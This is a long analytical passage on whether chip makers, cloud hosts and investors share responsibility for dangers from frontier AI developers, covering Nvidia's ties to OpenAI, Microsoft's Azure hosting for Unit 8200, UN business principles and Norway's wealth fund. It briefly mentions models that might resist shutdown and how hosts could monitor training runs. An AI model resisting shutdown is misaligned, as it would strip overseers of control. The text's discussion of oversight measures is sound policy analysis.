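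A supplier could also meet a duty to heed a warning without ending its service. IDM notes that many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally trigger mandatory measures to reduce it. The supplier could ask to see safety tests, or write a right to suspend service into the contract. Such a duty would place little burden on an ordinary start-up, because no credible expert thinks its product might kill everyone. It is still hard to say how many experts must issue a warning, or how good their reasons must be, before a supplier has to act on it.

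### The worried insider and the incurious sceptic

Suppose two engineers do the same job at a frontier developer. One has studied the arguments and believes there is a 10% chance the work will end in human extinction. The other has heard that some people worry about this, assumes it is science fiction, and has never spent an hour finding out. The law usually treats consciously taking a risk as worse than failing to notice it, so the first engineer looks more culpable. That seems perverse, because it would reward people for not thinking and let a company protect its staff from blame by discouraging them from reading about the danger.

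Part of the answer is that someone who believes in a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. The worried engineer may think that her work makes a catastrophe less likely, or that a less careful company would otherwise build the technology first. Marks says companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors and partly because of commercial pressure. The engineer does nothing wrong if her reasons are good, but if she privately thinks they are bad and stays for the money, she is more culpable than her colleague, and her honesty about the danger does not seem to excuse her.

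The incurious engineer also bears some blame. His failure to inquire is a benighting act like the doctor's. He has less excuse, because his employer has published a warning and senior colleagues have discussed it in public. How much blame he deserves depends on how easily he could have found out more and what he would have done then. If he would have carried on anyway, his ignorance made no difference to his conduct, and he looks little better than a colleague who knew and didn't care.

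Insiders who speak openly about the danger also give suppliers, customers and legislators information they can act on. It would be a mistake to treat Hubinger's statement as an admission of guilt and an uninformed colleague's silence as proof of innocence. A sceptic who has read the warnings, looked hard for the best replies and still thinks the danger is remote has a much better defence than an engineer who never looked, because if the sceptic is wrong, the mistake is an honest one.

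## Nvidia: selling what others might sell instead

A supplier that takes the warnings about AI seriously may still say that refusing to sell would achieve nothing, because a competitor would make the sale. Bruno Tesch's lawyer tried this argument after the verdict. The argument is stronger for Nvidia than it was for Tesch, because Nvidia has real competitors and its chips have many good uses. But Nvidia also backs its customers publicly and financially, which makes it harder to replace.

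### What Nvidia supplies

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. GPUs were originally for video games, but the same ability makes them suitable for training AI models. The company now sells whole racks of GPUs with the networking and software that make them work as one machine. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that the company does not report sales for training separately from sales for inference, which means running a finished model. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of its revenue depends on training new frontier models.

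Analysts commonly put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in 2024 and 2025 at 80% or more. Its share of the computing power that developers use is lower, because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres.

Developers often rent Nvidia's chips from cloud providers, but Nvidia still knows who some of them are. In its quarterly report for the period to July 2026, Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from its customers. The report doesn't name the company, but OpenAI has long described itself in those words.

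### Owning part of the customer

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). At the end of July it held $99 billion in equity investments and had promised another $25 billion.

Nvidia's largest known investment is in OpenAI. The Next Web's *NVIDIA tops $40bn in AI equity bets in 2026* reports that it put in $30 billion in late February. An earlier plan was for up to $100 billion, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then chief executive, as saying Nvidia would invest "one step at a time". Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

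In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's payments for a planned data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia may have to pay if OpenAI defaults on its leases. In exchange, the campus will use Nvidia's hardware almost exclusively. Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's estimate that each generation of equipment there could mean about 1.5 million GPUs and $150–200 billion in revenue.

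A firm that only sells, like the gun dealer in Kutz's example, has what it wants once the customer pays. Nvidia's shares in OpenAI gain value only if OpenAI prospers, and the guarantee could cost it a great deal of money if OpenAI fails. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, Nvidia therefore shares more of its customer's purpose than an ordinary seller does. Nvidia's $30 billion is also a separate contribution, because it would help pay for OpenAI's chips even if OpenAI bought them all from another company.

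Analysts worry about this for a different reason. Osmonbekov quotes the analyst James Kisner, who says a cynic could accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand. The danger for investors is that sales and shares would fall together. The concern about complicity is that Nvidia may be making some of the training possible, not just competing to supply training that would happen anyway.

Investing also gives Nvidia access to information. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts that before financing a customer's data centre Nvidia looks "very deeply" at the company and its plans. If Nvidia can examine a developer's finances that closely, it can also ask for the developer's safety tests, and it would have trouble claiming later that it had no way to find out what they showed.

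Nvidia's stake doesn't give it control of OpenAI, though. At the valuation OpenAI announced with the February funding round, $30 billion bought less than 4% of the company. Nvidia probably has more influence as a guarantor, because it holds an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts of computing at the Ohio campus, which it can use at its sole discretion. An investor who presses for better safeguards may do more good than a seller who walks away, but an investor who has this influence and never uses it is harder to defend than a seller who never had it.

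### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. What makes it wrong to help is the harm that the help does.
2. The harm it does is the difference between what happens if I help and what happens if I refuse.
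3. If I refuse, someone else will give the same help, with the same result.
4. So my help does no harm.
5. So it is not wrong for me to help.

Glover separates this from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answers that claim with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch. In the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go as hungry as they did after the first raid. Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred acts to produce a noticeable harm, each act accounts for a hundredth of it. A company that makes cooling pumps for a data centre therefore can't treat its contribution as nothing just because nobody could detect its effect.

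Dividing the harm doesn't answer someone who really would be replaced. For that case, Glover looks at side effects, especially the influence of one person's refusal on others. William Pitt, the British prime minister, had made a similar point about the slave trade in 1792. Opponents of abolition said foreign traders would take over whatever business Britain gave up, and Pitt asked how the trade would ever end if every nation waited for all the others. Foreign traders did carry on for decades after Britain stopped in 1807, but by then Britain could press them to stop without facing the objection that its own ships were still in the trade.

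If a refusal would have no side effects, someone who judges acts only by their results must accept the argument. Other philosophers reject the first two steps. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. Otherwise three chip makers could each sell to a reckless developer and use the other two as an excuse. Glover also discusses Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's statement that lies might come into the world, but not through him. On that view, what matters is what I do, and my replacement is responsible for what he does. Glover was wary of this view because it can put a clean conscience ahead of what happens to other people.

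The argument would also excuse a hired killer whose rival would have taken the same contract. He is still a murderer, and hardly anyone thinks the rival's existence is even a mitigating factor. But replaceability does affect what a contributor should do when refusing requires a sacrifice and the help also does some good. Closing a factory to prevent a disaster makes sense, but it is much harder to defend to the people who lose their jobs if the same disaster will happen anyway with someone else's parts. Lepora and Goodin's measure of centrality reflects this, since a contribution counts for less when the wrong could easily happen without it.

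### Could anyone else supply the chips?

Step 3 depends entirely on the facts, and Nvidia's own advertising doesn't help its case. In a statement Nvidia published in May 2026, Huang called the company the only platform that "runs in every cloud, powers every frontier and open source model". This overstates how much developers depend on Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it designs itself. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, and in October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million TPUs. The same month, OpenAI agreed to take six gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026.

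So every large American developer could, in time, do without Nvidia, though it is less clear how long this would take. Engineers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it. Rivals would also need more manufacturing capacity. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so if Nvidia stopped selling, its rivals could expand quickly only by taking over its capacity at TSMC. Huawei could not do this because American rules prevent it from using TSMC. Its chips matter mainly to Chinese developers, and an American developer could hardly switch to them.

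A made-up example shows how partial replacement works. Suppose Nvidia refuses to supply a developer that would have used a million of its GPUs each year. Rivals replace 40% of them in the first year, 80% in the second and all of them from the third. The developer's loss, measured in years of Nvidia's supply, is:

$$(1 - 0.4) + (1 - 0.8) = 0.8$$

Nvidia's refusal would deprive this developer of a little under ten months' worth of chips. This would affect the project but not stop it.

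The result changes if Nvidia refuses only one developer while chips are scarce. Nvidia says it is short of some supplies, so the refused chips would go to the next customer, which might be another frontier developer. The refusal would then slow one company but might not slow the industry. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the developer that gets the chips is more careful than the one that was refused.

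Nvidia's financial support may be harder to replace than its chips. Nvidia says in its quarterly report that AI model makers currently cannot secure the long-term contracts and financing they need, and that this could delay their projects. It gives this as its reason for offering guarantees, so it can't easily claim that the guarantees make no difference. A rival could offer similar help, as AMD did when it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each. But only a very rich company could guarantee $105 billion.

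### What a delay would be worth

Take the cloud provider's figures again, with eight million lives to save and eight billion at stake. Suppose that the benefits arrive evenly over ten years and that Nvidia's refusal would delay the programme by six months. The delay then costs about 400,000 lives. It is worth that cost if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than:

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{5}}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 0.005\%$$

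This is a very small reduction, but a delay wouldn't necessarily achieve it. A six-month delay helps if researchers use the time to find better safeguards or a legislature uses it to pass a law. It may not help if the developer saves up money and ideas and then trains a much larger model all at once, or if a less scrupulous rival takes the lead. Safety researchers also need chips. A supplier that wants to justify a refusal by its effects therefore has to say what people would do with the extra time, and one that calls a short delay worthless has to explain why nobody would use it.

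### Chips for everyone and chips for OpenAI

Nvidia can also say that its chips are general-purpose goods. Scientists use GPUs to forecast the weather and to simulate how a drug might bind to a protein. A chip seller, like a telephone company, can't be responsible for everything its customers do.

This is a good defence for a distributor who sells a few standard machines to a stranger, but it covers less of Nvidia's business than the range of possible uses suggests. Estrada (2026) reports Nvidia's CFO as saying that about half of its data center business comes from customers other than the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. This is weaker evidence of variety than it sounds, because those other customers include AI start-ups and smaller clouds that rent machines to AI companies, and even to the hyperscalers themselves. In a statement Nvidia published in August 2026, Huang said that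 a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout". Nvidia therefore knows that its sales are not spread evenly over the good uses of its chips.

The Ohio campus is the clearest case of a sale to a known customer. Nvidia knows that the tenant is OpenAI, that the computers will need about 4.25 gigawatts of power and that construction has nine phases. One test of whether a deal is general is whether it would make sense with a different buyer. The hardware sale would, since a group of hospitals could use the same racks, and Nvidia's report discusses finding a replacement tenant if OpenAI defaults. But Nvidia gave its guarantee specifically to let OpenAI expand, so that part of the deal is not general.

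Because Nvidia knows its customer, it knowingly contributes to whatever that customer predictably does, even if nobody has labelled particular machines for training. This holds even though OpenAI will use much of the campus to answer ordinary people's questions, which matters when weighing the good the campus does. If only a tenth of one generation of the campus's GPUs trained new models, that would still be 150,000 GPUs, and the income from answering questions helps pay for training.

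Nvidia's relationship with Anthropic is closer to tailoring. Nvidia calls it a "deep technology partnership", and the two companies have said they will adapt Anthropic's models to Nvidia's chips and future Nvidia chips to Anthropic's work. On Kutz's account, engineers on that project plausibly intend to do their part in building Anthropic's models, although Nvidia will also sell the resulting chips to other customers.

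### TSMC and ASML

Nvidia depends on other firms in turn, and it pays them to grow. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. According to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026), its commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion by November. Kress has said that some suppliers may need capital and that Nvidia wants to provide it.

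TSMC is one step further than Nvidia from the training of a model, and ASML is further still. ASML is the hardest of the three to replace, although distance alone would make it the least responsible. AMD can replace some of Nvidia's chips within a year or two, but nobody could replace ASML that quickly. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019, and by late 2025 a Chinese team had built a prototype but had not made a working chip with it.

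Lepora and Goodin's formula doesn't settle how to judge ASML, whose contribution is remote but central, because it doesn't specify which should count for more. Distance matters partly because a remote supplier may not know how its products are used, but ASML knows that AI is driving its orders. The better reason is that a distant supplier usually can't stop the harmful use without stopping many good ones. ASML's machines also help make chips for phones, cars and hospital scanners, and ASML can't sell a machine that works only for those. TSMC can be more selective. It stopped taking orders from Huawei in 2020, when American rules required it to. Nvidia can refuse a particular developer, at least when it deals with that developer directly.

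ASML's distance from the harm should therefore do more to excuse it from a duty to stop selling than from all responsibility. A firm that nobody can replace, but that can't separate good uses from bad ones, has a strong reason to support rules that let companies further down the chain do so. If it lobbied against every such rule, it could no longer claim as an excuse that it had no way to be selective.

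### Huang's view and the conditions on sale

PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, left on 12 November and that Kress took over temporarily. Huang had been publicly sceptical of the worst predictions about AI. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's Dario Amodei said about AI, and argued that companies should develop it in the open if they want it to be safe. In January 2026 he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with "doomer" stories out of science fiction. If he had studied the best opposing arguments, this would be the honest sceptic's defence. But complaining that a warning does damage doesn't answer it, and he had an enormous financial interest in the warning being wrong.

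In its quarterly report, Nvidia discusses worries about AI mainly as a source of regulation that could hurt sales. The American government sets the main conditions on those sales, and has required licences for exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Under a recent scheme, Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to particular Chinese customers after the chips are inspected in the United States and a 25% tariff is paid. China's government then restricted the purchases, and Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of what the licences allow.

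Nvidia objects that export controls put it at a disadvantage and benefit competitors whose products are less likely to face restrictions. This is the replaceability argument again, and it seems to contradict Huang's boast that Nvidia's is the only platform in every cloud. Both can be true at different times. Chinese developers couldn't quickly find chips as good as Nvidia's, but the money they now spend on Huawei's chips helps Huawei catch up. A refusal to sell may therefore do the most good early on and less each year.

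Members of Congress proposed further conditions in 2025. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to be able to verify their location, so that smugglers could not take them to forbidden countries unnoticed. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer scarce chips to American customers before exporting them. Nvidia said the second bill addressed a problem that did not exist. During the wider debate about controls built into chips, its security chief wrote that a hidden "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. That is a serious objection to remote shutdown, but a weaker one to chips that only report their approximate location.

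These measures sort buyers mainly by country and don't take into account whether an American developer has tested its models or can keep them under control. A supplier could require safety results by contract before each large delivery, without putting a kill switch in the chips. The developer might go to AMD instead. That is a real obstacle when Nvidia is selling hardware that others also sell, but much less of one when OpenAI wants Nvidia to guarantee another 3.8 gigawatts. Nvidia has already made its guarantee conditional on the use of its own chips, so it could make the next one conditional on safety tests.

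## Microsoft and Unit 8200: cloud services that can be withdrawn

Once Nvidia has delivered a chip, it can do little about how the buyer uses it. A cloud provider keeps the machines and rents out their use, so it can usually withdraw the service. Microsoft withdrew services from part of the Israeli military in September 2025, after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

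### The recordings

Unit 8200 is roughly the Israeli army's equivalent of the American National Security Agency. Its own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to track everyone. The *Guardian* and two partners, including +972 Magazine, published their investigation on 6 August 2025. +972's article, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, reports that Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure, the company's cloud platform. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then worked together daily.

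By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources told them that officers had used the unit's archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Another said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the recordings. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

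Microsoft denied that its leaders had supported any such project. A spokesperson said that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that the company had never known that the unit collected civilians' calls. One intelligence source thought executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. Much like the argument against Weinbacher, this is an opinion about what other people must have realised, and it comes from an anonymous source. In this case, though, leaked documents support at least the claim that the engineers cooperated closely.

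### Two reviews

After an earlier investigation, Microsoft (2025) reported on 15 May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. The company added that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry does on other companies' clouds.

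After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the inquiry had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of cloud storage in the Netherlands (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions. Its standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

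Microsoft treats customers' content as private, so nobody at the company had opened the ministry's files, and the investigators relied on Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

This limit doesn't fully explain why the first review found nothing, because the second found its evidence in Microsoft's own records. By then reporters had told the company which unit, which country and what kind of data to look for. Without those leads, an honest reviewer might have seen only a military customer that used a lot of storage.

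### What the withdrawal achieved

Unit 8200 had probably moved most of the recordings before Microsoft acted. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries the *Guardian*'s report, describes an archive of up to 8,000 terabytes that the unit apparently moved out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft's decision may therefore have mainly changed where the unit keeps its recordings.

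Withdrawing a service can also have unwanted effects. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, the restrictions are reportedly complicating the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, because he is challenging the authentication of six recordings.

Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, was published in June 2026. It confirms the earlier findings and lists five changes, including better human rights checks before national security contracts and more ways for employees to raise concerns. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI. In May 2026, after reports that Microsoft's head in Israel had left, EFF welcomed the departure as a sign of accountability but complained that the company had not explained it or said exactly which services it had suspended.

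The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about Microsoft to Ireland's data protection regulator in December 2025. Gore-Langton's *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (2026) reports that protesters entered the building site in November 2026. A group of investors wants Microsoft to report on how well it prevents such misuse. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), they object that the June summary neither takes responsibility for harm nor mentions remedy. Their proposal won just over 26% of the vote in 2025, and shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December 2026.

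### Causing, contributing and being linked

Microsoft and these investors both appeal to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025) quotes the board's claim that its programme is "firmly aligned" with them. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted the principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, but they are not legally binding. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses the same framework in its guidelines for multinational companies. Governments that adopt those guidelines must set up an office to handle complaints.

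The principles distinguish three ways in which a company can be involved in a harm:

| Involvement | What it requires | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causing | Its own conduct produces the harm | Stop, and help repair the harm |
| Contributing | Its conduct enables, encourages or motivates someone else to do harm | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help repair it |
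| Being directly linked | A business partner does harm connected with the company's products or services, without the company contributing | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider leaving if that fails |

The UN human rights office gives examples of businesses causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. A restaurant causes discrimination if it turns customers away because of their race. An internet company contributes to harm if it gives users' data to a government that uses it to track down dissidents. A clothing retailer is directly linked to child labour if its supplier, in breach of contract, passes embroidery on to children working at home.

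It is hard to distinguish contributing to a harm from being linked to it, and a company can go from being linked to contributing without doing anything new. Ruggie wrote in 2017 that the distinction depends on how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to reduce it were. The OECD's guidance lists similar factors and excludes trivial contributions. The UN human rights office applied this reasoning to banks the same year. A bank that learns of a client's abuses and does nothing reasonable about them may eventually count as contributing, because its inaction helps them continue. A company can also go from contributing to being only linked by taking effective precautions.

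Under the principles, leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company should use the leverage it has and, if that is too little, try to get more, perhaps by acting with other customers or suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship. Before leaving, it should ask whether doing so would itself harm people's rights.

Ending a relationship is harder when it is "crucial", meaning that the other party provides something essential to the company's business for which no reasonable alternative source exists. A company that stays in such a relationship still has to show that it is trying to reduce the harm, and it has to accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change.

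### Which was Microsoft?

If the reporting is right, Microsoft was contributing to the harm, because it had adapted Azure to the unit's needs, its engineers worked on the project daily, and the archive could not have grown as it did on the military's existing servers. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), which introduces a joint letter with Amnesty International and others, also uses the word "contributing" for the company's role. On Microsoft's account, it had a standard commercial relationship with a customer that broke its terms, which looks more like the example of the retailer and the embroidery.

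The June summary includes a commitment to identify harms that Microsoft may "cause, contribute to, or be directly linked with", but does not classify this one. Under the principles, a company is expected to help repair harm it contributed to, but not harm it was only linked to. Someone detained for months because of a recorded call would therefore have a claim on Microsoft's help only if Microsoft had contributed to the harm.

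The partnership with Unit 8200 was hardly crucial to Microsoft financially. According to internal documents from 2023, it was expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even a billion dollars over five years would average $200 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year. Microsoft had some leverage over the unit because it could switch off the storage, but it had far less once the unit had copied its data elsewhere.

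One source told the reporters that the unit would have spent less on buying its own servers than on using Azure. If so, Microsoft was easier to replace than the project's scale suggests, although buying and installing that much equipment would still have taken time. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, being replaceable makes Microsoft's help less central to the surveillance, but it doesn't make that help innocent once the company knew what the unit was doing.

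### A sale ends and a service continues

A company that sells a year's worth of computing equipment in January and learns in August that the buyer is misusing it made its whole contribution in ignorance. It may owe the victims something, and it should certainly refuse another order, but it can't take back the machines. If it instead rents out the same equipment from January, learns of the misuse at the end of August and carries on until the end of December, it makes the last third of its contribution knowingly.

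Whether a host is complicit therefore isn't settled when it signs the contract. Each month of service is a new contribution, made with whatever the host knows by then. Bruno Tesch was in a similar position, although he sold goods, because the SS kept reordering. But Tesch could stop only future deliveries, while a host can also cut off what the customer is already using.

A seller can truthfully say that it has no control over a product after the sale, but a host can withdraw its service. If the host knows about a wrong and keeps the service running, it has chosen to do so. It may have good reasons, such as protecting other people who depend on the service, but it needs to give them.

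### OpenAI's and Anthropic's landlords

The companies that host frontier developers are tied to them much more closely than Microsoft was to Unit 8200. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, a stake that later funding rounds diluted, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. The next month, OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with Amazon over seven years. In February 2026 it expanded that deal by $100 billion, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

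Three of Anthropic's shareholders also host its models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity, and Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon built a group of data centres in Indiana, called Project Rainier, largely for Anthropic and equipped them with Amazon's own chips.

If a developer is wrongly endangering the public, a host like this is contributing to the danger, and "directly linked" is too weak a description. The developer trains on the host's machines, the host may have designed them for this customer, and the host's managers have read the warnings. A company that rents the developer a few servers to run its payroll is at most linked to the danger.

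A cloud host and an AI developer each have leverage over the other. The host can credibly threaten to suspend a large training run because the developer can't quickly find hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere, especially while they are scarce. But Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in future revenue its commercial customers had contracted for, so cutting OpenAI off would hurt Microsoft far more than cutting off Unit 8200 did.

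That does not make the relationship crucial in the UN's sense, which requires that it provide something the company needs and can't get elsewhere. A big customer's money doesn't obviously qualify. The developers also supply models that the hosts resell or build into their own products, but Microsoft can buy models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google makes its own. A host that would lose a great deal of money by leaving may therefore still have no excuse to stay.

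### What a host can see and ask for

A host can learn a good deal without reading a customer's data. It knows how many chips the customer is using, for how long, how much power they draw and how heavily they communicate with one another. From this it can estimate the size of a training run. If 50,000 chips each perform up to $10^{15}$ operations a second and achieve 40% of that over 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), the run uses roughly:

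$$50{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 5.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 10^{26} \text{ operations}$$

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments could have cloud providers keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and help enforce rules. However, the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, because it doesn't show what the model can do, whether it resists shutdown or whether its developer has tested it.

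The host has to ask for that information. Before a run above an agreed size, it could require the developer to provide a safety plan and name an independent auditor. The contract could oblige the developer to report serious incidents within days and to complete the tests in its own published policy before releasing the model. If the developer refused, the host could first withhold more chips, then pause the run, and end the contract only as a last resort. These terms would be much easier to negotiate before signing than after work on a data centre has begun.

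A host also learns about its customers from its own staff. The investors' filing states that Microsoft employees had raised the same risks since 2024, and that the company fired four workers who took part in protests in 2025. Microsoft has since opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. If staff don't trust it, the company will again depend on journalists to find out what its customers are doing.

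### Privacy, rivalry and power

Cloud customers include hospitals, banks and newspapers, and few of them would stay with a host that searched their files whenever someone accused them of wrongdoing. Microsoft's refusal to read the ministry's data protects those customers too. But a host can ask a developer for test results without reading its files, so privacy is a poor reason to ask for nothing. To protect the developer's privacy, an auditor could examine the model and tell the host only whether the developer had met the agreed conditions.

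Commercial interest is harder to deal with. Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, so it could use a safety demand to slow a rival or learn its secrets, or it could overlook bad results to protect its investment. An outside auditor would help with both problems. Google could also help by applying the same conditions to its own Gemini models, which would show customers that it was willing to bear the burden itself.

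Even an impartial host would hold great power over businesses that have broken no law. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010 and the social network Parler in 2021, and people who approved of one decision often disliked the other. The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, objects to the campaign at Microsoft on similar grounds. It welcomed the defeat of the shareholder proposal, which it considers part of a movement to boycott Israel (ADL 2025). According to GeekWire, the proposal covered misuse by customers generally, but its critics are right that whoever decides which customers to investigate can favour one side.

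The domination account of risk gives a reason to object both to a developer that can endanger the public and to a host that can shut down the developer, if either can do so at its own discretion. Published terms, advance notice and a chance to reply would limit the host's power. Microsoft did some of this when it relied on an existing rule and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied. A law that set the conditions for everyone would be better, since voters could change it.

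### An archive and a forecast

Unit 8200's surveillance was a specific practice with identifiable victims. Investigators could look for evidence that it had happened, Microsoft's terms already forbade it, and privacy is a recognised human right. A cloud provider worried about AI catastrophe, by contrast, has only disputed estimates of something that may never occur, and its customer can reply that it is breaking no rule.

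The Guiding Principles cover potential harms. They measure severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right, and companies should deal with the most severe harms first. Human extinction would be the most severe harm by all three measures. But the principles don't specify how unlikely a disaster must be before a company may ignore it, so they can't settle the disagreement between Hubinger and LeCun. They give much clearer support for asking a developer for safety tests than for cutting it off because somebody has published an alarming estimate of the risk.

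A cloud host may also lose its leverage over an AI developer sooner than over a customer like Unit 8200, which needed to store thousands of terabytes for as long as it wanted to search them. A finished AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fits into about two terabytes if each takes two bytes, so a developer could copy it to another host far more easily. The developer would still need many machines to serve the public, but not the ones that trained the model. If a host waits for proof of harm, as Microsoft did, it may be able to withdraw its service only after losing most of its power to prevent the danger.

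## Norway's wealth fund: owning the whole market

Microsoft knew that Israel's defence ministry was its customer, but many of Microsoft's shareholders don't know they own it, because they invest through funds that buy almost every large listed company. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil and gas income abroad in much the same way. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (Norwegian School of Economics, NHH, 2026) describes it as the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, with holdings in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries. For two decades the fund tried to avoid complicity by refusing to own certain companies. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions, partly because they might have applied to the biggest American technology companies.

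### Why owning a share might be complicity

In 2002 the Norwegian government asked a committee led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver to propose ethical guidelines for the fund. The committee reported in June 2003, and guidelines in line with its proposal took effect in December 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007).

The committee's reasoning appears in English in the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*, which uses the fund's old name. The committee distinguished between trying to influence a wrongdoer, avoiding complicity and punishing past wrongs, and it thought punishment was not an investor's role. In its view, the fund should sell shares on ethical grounds only to avoid complicity in what a company is likely to do next. The fund can therefore keep its shares in a company that has behaved badly but taken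 steps to prevent a repetition.

The committee conceded that trading in shares has no direct effect on a company's cash flow, so anyone who looks only at consequences will rarely find an investor complicit. But it thought a person could support a wrong without being needed for it. Someone who holds the door open for a bank robber is an accomplice, even if the robber could easily have opened it himself. Merely benefiting from a crime does not make someone an accomplice. The robber's children are not accomplices just because his crimes paid for their upbringing, and neither is a salesman who sells more burglar alarms when burglaries increase.

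On this basis the committee concluded that owning shares or bonds in a company that can be expected to act in grossly unethical ways may be complicity. It gave three reasons: the investor seeks returns from the company, has a lasting connection with it, and was free not to invest. The first reason doesn't clearly separate the investor from the robber's children, who also live off the proceeds. The third accounts for most of the difference, since children don't choose their father.

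The committee also worried that if the concept of complicity covered very indirect connections, almost everyone would be complicit and the charge would lose its force. The committee would have excluded makers of key components of cluster bombs, but not a company that made the screws.

### "Unacceptable risk"

Some of the guidelines exclude companies for what they make, such as tobacco or cluster munitions. Others concern conduct, and apply when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a company contributes to or is responsible for serious wrongs, including human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption.

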